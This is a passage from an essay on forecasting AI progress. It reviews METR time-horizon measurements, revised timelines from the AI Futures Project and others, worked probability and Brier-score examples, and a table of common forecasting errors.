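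They also note that surveys, markets and models of compute have all moved towards earlier dates for human-level AI, and they think this agreement strengthens the evidence. The agreement is probably weaker evidence than it seems, because the people who answer surveys and bet in markets have seen the same METR charts as the modellers.

### How the forecasts have done

Forecasting panels have tended to underestimate AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert predicted that AI would score 14 per cent on a hard coding benchmark, but it scored 33 per cent. The institute's panels also predicted that the best 80 per cent time horizon would be about 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, but METR had already measured 3.1 hours by May. If the horizon kept doubling every 131 days, it would reach nearly 11 hours by the end of December.

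*AI 2027* overestimated how fast AI would progress. The AI Futures Project, which published it, first estimated that progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and later at about 75 per cent. An event that the scenario placed 24 months after publication would take 37 months at the first rate and 32 at the second. But Lifland and colleagues now calculate that, if METR is right about Anthropic, AI's contribution to the speed of AI research is five months ahead of the scenario.

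Ajeya Cotra's January 2026 forecast was more accurate than she feared in March. GPT-6 Astra's reported time horizon of one working week is right at the upper end of her range, about 40 hours, so progress that year was faster than she expected but still within her range.

Metaculus's history is harder to interpret. Sarma and colleagues report that its forecasts for general AI have moved from about 50 years away to about five. More recently, its forecast date for "weakly general AI" has moved later, even though AI kept improving. One possible reason is that such a question resolves only when a single system passes a particular list of tests, which companies may not bother to run.

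### The revisions of November 2026

The AI Futures Project has published enough forecasts for outsiders to follow its changes of mind. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, in large part because the group now expected AI to help less with research before full automation. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. (An automated coder is AI good enough that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.) In August, Lifland and colleagues moved their dates slightly earlier again and wrote that better methods had made them somewhat more confident.

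Less than three months later, the forecasts had shifted by years. According to Mowshowitz, Eli Lifland's median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher, which could replace a company's whole human research staff, went from about 2030 to 2027. The group also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

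METR's assessment of Anthropic was the largest single cause. Lifland and colleagues take it to mean that AI has made progress there 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4 per cent chance to a speed-up that large by November 2026. They estimated the new date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste (the skill of choosing good experiments) | July or September 2027 |
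| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing productivity gain from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Run the full model and keep only the runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The dates fall within about a year and a half of each other, but the true uncertainty is larger. Most of these methods use Anthropic's data or METR's interpretation of that data, so one error could shift several dates in the same direction. At the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2-fold. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

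If the model gave the observed speed-up less than a 4 per cent chance, the forecast in the last row also keeps fewer than one in 25 of the model's runs and relies on a part of the model that nobody expected to need. A surprise that large is evidence against the model. If a forecaster had thought the model and a rival equally likely to be right, and the rival had given the speed-up a 30 per cent chance, then after seeing the speed-up she should give the first model a probability of only 4/(4 + 30), or about 12 per cent. Lifland and colleagues looked for what was wrong with their model but reached no strong conclusion.

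Christiano also revised his forecast because of METR's report, and because of how well AI now does research in computer science and mathematics. He said his most obvious past mistake was expecting slower progress. Mowshowitz thinks much of this revision came late, since the companies had been describing a similar pace for months. His own forecast is more moderate. He thinks the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat under 50 per cent, but he would be surprised if there were nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. Mother Jones calls the expectation of a takeover within months an outlier view even among the people who worry most about AI, most of whom think such extreme risks are more likely a few years away.

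### Why some panels still expect 2050

In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert still expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in about 2050. The definition was demanding, requiring AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that isn't mainly physical.

The word "every" makes the date much later, because the date depends on the hardest occupation. Suppose there are 200 such occupations, and by some year AI has a 99 per cent chance of meeting the standard in each. If the chances were independent, the probability of AI meeting it in all 200 would be only 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13 per cent. Real occupations share many skills, so the effect is smaller, but it still makes the date later. The survey also predates METR's report on Anthropic.

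The definition can't explain the whole gap. According to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*, Patel predicts AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, which is a higher standard and 20 years earlier. Sarma and colleagues report that asking about the same definition in different ways can move survey dates by 10 to 15 years. They also find that people in the same organisation, with the same data and definition, disagree widely.

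### One question, worked through

Will METR measure a 50 per cent time horizon of at least 167 hours, one working month, by the end of 2027? This question is narrower than a question about AGI. It also has a practical use, since Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should reconsider any plan based on slow progress once AI completes multi-week software projects on its own.

Forecasters need to settle in advance what counts as a yes. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to do this for somebody else's forecast. Anthropic had predicted powerful AI by early 2027 without defining it precisely enough to check. Redwood Research wrote a testable definition, gave the prediction about a 6 per cent chance, and regretted that Anthropic had made no intermediate predictions that could fail sooner. For the working month, these rules would do:

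1. The answer is yes if METR publishes a central estimate of at least 167 hours for any AI system by 31 December 2027. "At least 170 hours" counts.
2. If METR has changed its tasks, its newest set applies.
3. If METR says that its tasks are too short to measure 167 hours, the ECI decides. Each five points above the last model that METR could measure count as one doubling.

The third rule may well be needed, because timing people on long tasks takes so much work. One attempt at a 167-hour task takes a month of full-time work, so three attempts at each of 20 tasks would take five years of work. In January 2026, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks. If GPT-6 Astra, with an ECI of 166 and a horizon of 40 hours, were the last model METR could measure, a later model would need an ECI of about 176 under this rule.

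The starting value is that same 40 hours, in early September 2026, which rests on Faisal's uncertain second-hand report. METR published its update 78 days after Astra's release. With the same delay, a model that counts must appear by mid-October 2027, 406 days after Astra. Growth from 40 to 167 hours takes log₂(167/40), or 2.06, doublings. A doubling time of d days therefore gives

chance of yes = Φ(406/d − 2.06)

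where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula assumes that errors in the starting value, the final measurement and the release date together have a standard deviation of one doubling. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 alone implies about 0.9.

| Path | Doubling time | Horizon by mid-October 2027 | Chance of yes | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower | 262 days | about 120 hours | 30% | 30% |
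| Steady | 131 days | about 340 hours | 85% | 50% |
| Faster | 89 days | about 940 hours | 99% | 20% |

The weights are judgements. Steady growth gets half because companies already have much of the money for 2027's chips and Faisal reports a recent doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which lies between the steady and faster paths. Slower growth gets 30 per cent because companies can't keep expanding reinforcement learning so fast, and governments or companies might deliberately slow development. The return to seven-month doublings that *METR Time Horizons* expected by 2027 hasn't happened, but there is still a year left. The faster path gets 20 per cent because METR found that the pace had doubled at one company, but the industry's public trend hasn't doubled.

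The forecast is the weighted average:

0.3 × 30 + 0.5 × 85 + 0.2 × 99 ≈ 71 per cent

A damped trend is a useful check. With φ = 0.95 a month, the steady path reaches only about 180 hours by mid-October, barely above the threshold. Someone who thinks damping is the right default should therefore forecast less than 71 per cent.

### Score it

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25.

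| Forecaster | Weights (slower, steady, faster) | Forecast | Score if yes | Score if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 60, 35, 5 | 53% | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Forecast above | 30, 50, 20 | 71% | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Enthusiast | 10, 45, 45 | 86% | 0.02 | 0.74 |

Exaggeration doesn't pay under this rule. If a forecaster believes the chance is p but announces q, she should expect a score of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

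The second term is zero only if she announces what she believes. If she believes 71 per cent but announces 90 to sound decisive, she raises her expected score from 0.21 to 0.24.

Moving ten points of weight from steady to slower growth lowers the forecast by 5.5 points, while moving ten points from steady to faster growth raises it by only 1.4. The forecast therefore depends mainly on the chance of a slowdown. Whether AI research is about to accelerate sharply hardly matters here, because steady growth would probably be enough.

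The starting value and the wording matter more than any reasonable change in the weights:

| Change, with everything else as before | Forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 71% |
| Astra's horizon was 20 hours | 46% |
| Astra's horizon was 80 hours | 90% |
| The question asks for 80 per cent success | 16% |

In the last row, growth would start from eight hours, because METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* found that 80 per cent horizons are about five times shorter than 50 per cent horizons. A reader who cares about real research would do better to ask when the 50 per cent horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks will reach a working month. At its pace from March to October 2026, it wouldn't get there until the middle of 2029.

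Forecasters should update the forecast with new data on a schedule. Suppose the best model released by the end of May 2027 has a horizon of 80 hours. On the slower path, the horizon would be about 82 hours by then, on the steady path 167 and on the faster path 328. With the same error of one doubling, Bayes' rule changes the weights on the three paths from 30, 50 and 20 per cent to about 49, 47 and 4 per cent. Only four and a half months would then remain for one more doubling, and the forecast would fall to about 40 per cent.

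One outcome can't establish who forecasts well, since events given a 71 per cent chance should fail to happen 29 times in 100. Forecasters learn faster from several short-term questions, such as whether OpenAI's agents will succeed on more than 60 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks by May 2027. If the odds of success keep growing as they did between March and October 2026, the agents will succeed on about 71 per cent of those tasks by then.

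### A medical question

In medicine, forecasters have to wait much longer to find out, for example, whether the FDA will approve at least 92 new drugs in 2035, twice as many as in 2025. Chance alone won't produce that many, because if approvals arrived at random around an average of 46 a year, the yearly count would typically vary by about seven.

If AI adds few good candidates, the chance that approvals double by 2035 might be 2 per cent. If the number of good candidates entering trials doubles by 2030, the extra drugs would arrive in 2038 after the usual eight years of trials and review. Approvals could double by 2035 only if those eight years fell to five, so the chance in this case might be 10 per cent. If powerful AI arrived in 2028 and multiplied the number of good candidates tenfold, the first of them could enter trials in mid-2029. Trials and review would then have to take less than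 about six years, and the chance might be 50 per cent.

With the same weights as before, though a forecast to 2035 really deserves less certain ones, the result is

0.3 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.2 × 50 ≈ 16 per cent

The 16 per cent forecast would score 0.03 if the answer is no and 0.71 if it is yes. Nearly two thirds of the 16 per cent comes from the faster path, and moving ten percentage points of weight there from the steady path would raise the forecast by 4 points. Whether AI research is about to accelerate explosively therefore matters much more for this question than for the forecast about the working month. The length of trials also matters much more here, because it didn't enter the other forecast.

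Nobody can score this forecast until January 2036, so a forecaster should publish it alongside one that can be scored sooner, such as how many new drugs will enter phase 1 trials in 2028. If that number hasn't risen, the forecaster should then lower the probability for 2035.

### Common errors

Each of these errors leaves a sign that a reader can check without technical knowledge.

| Error | How it shows |
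|---|---|
| Treating one curve as certain | The forecast has a range of dates but no probability that growth slows or stops |
| Changing the unit | The chart measures hours on software tests, but the conclusion is about jobs, intelligence or cures |
| Starting from a lucky record | The next few models fall below the line |
| Counting the same evidence several times | Many methods agree, and most of them rely on the same report |
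| Predicting a plateau without a date | "It can't go on forever" remains true whatever happens |
| Leaving a condition out of the headline | "If nobody slows down" appears only in a footnote, or only after the forecast has failed |
| Comparing different milestones | One person's date for automated coding stands next to another's date for AGI |
| Ignoring delays | The date for a discovery becomes the date for a treatment |
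| Revising without keeping the old forecast | Readers can find the new date but not the one it replaced |
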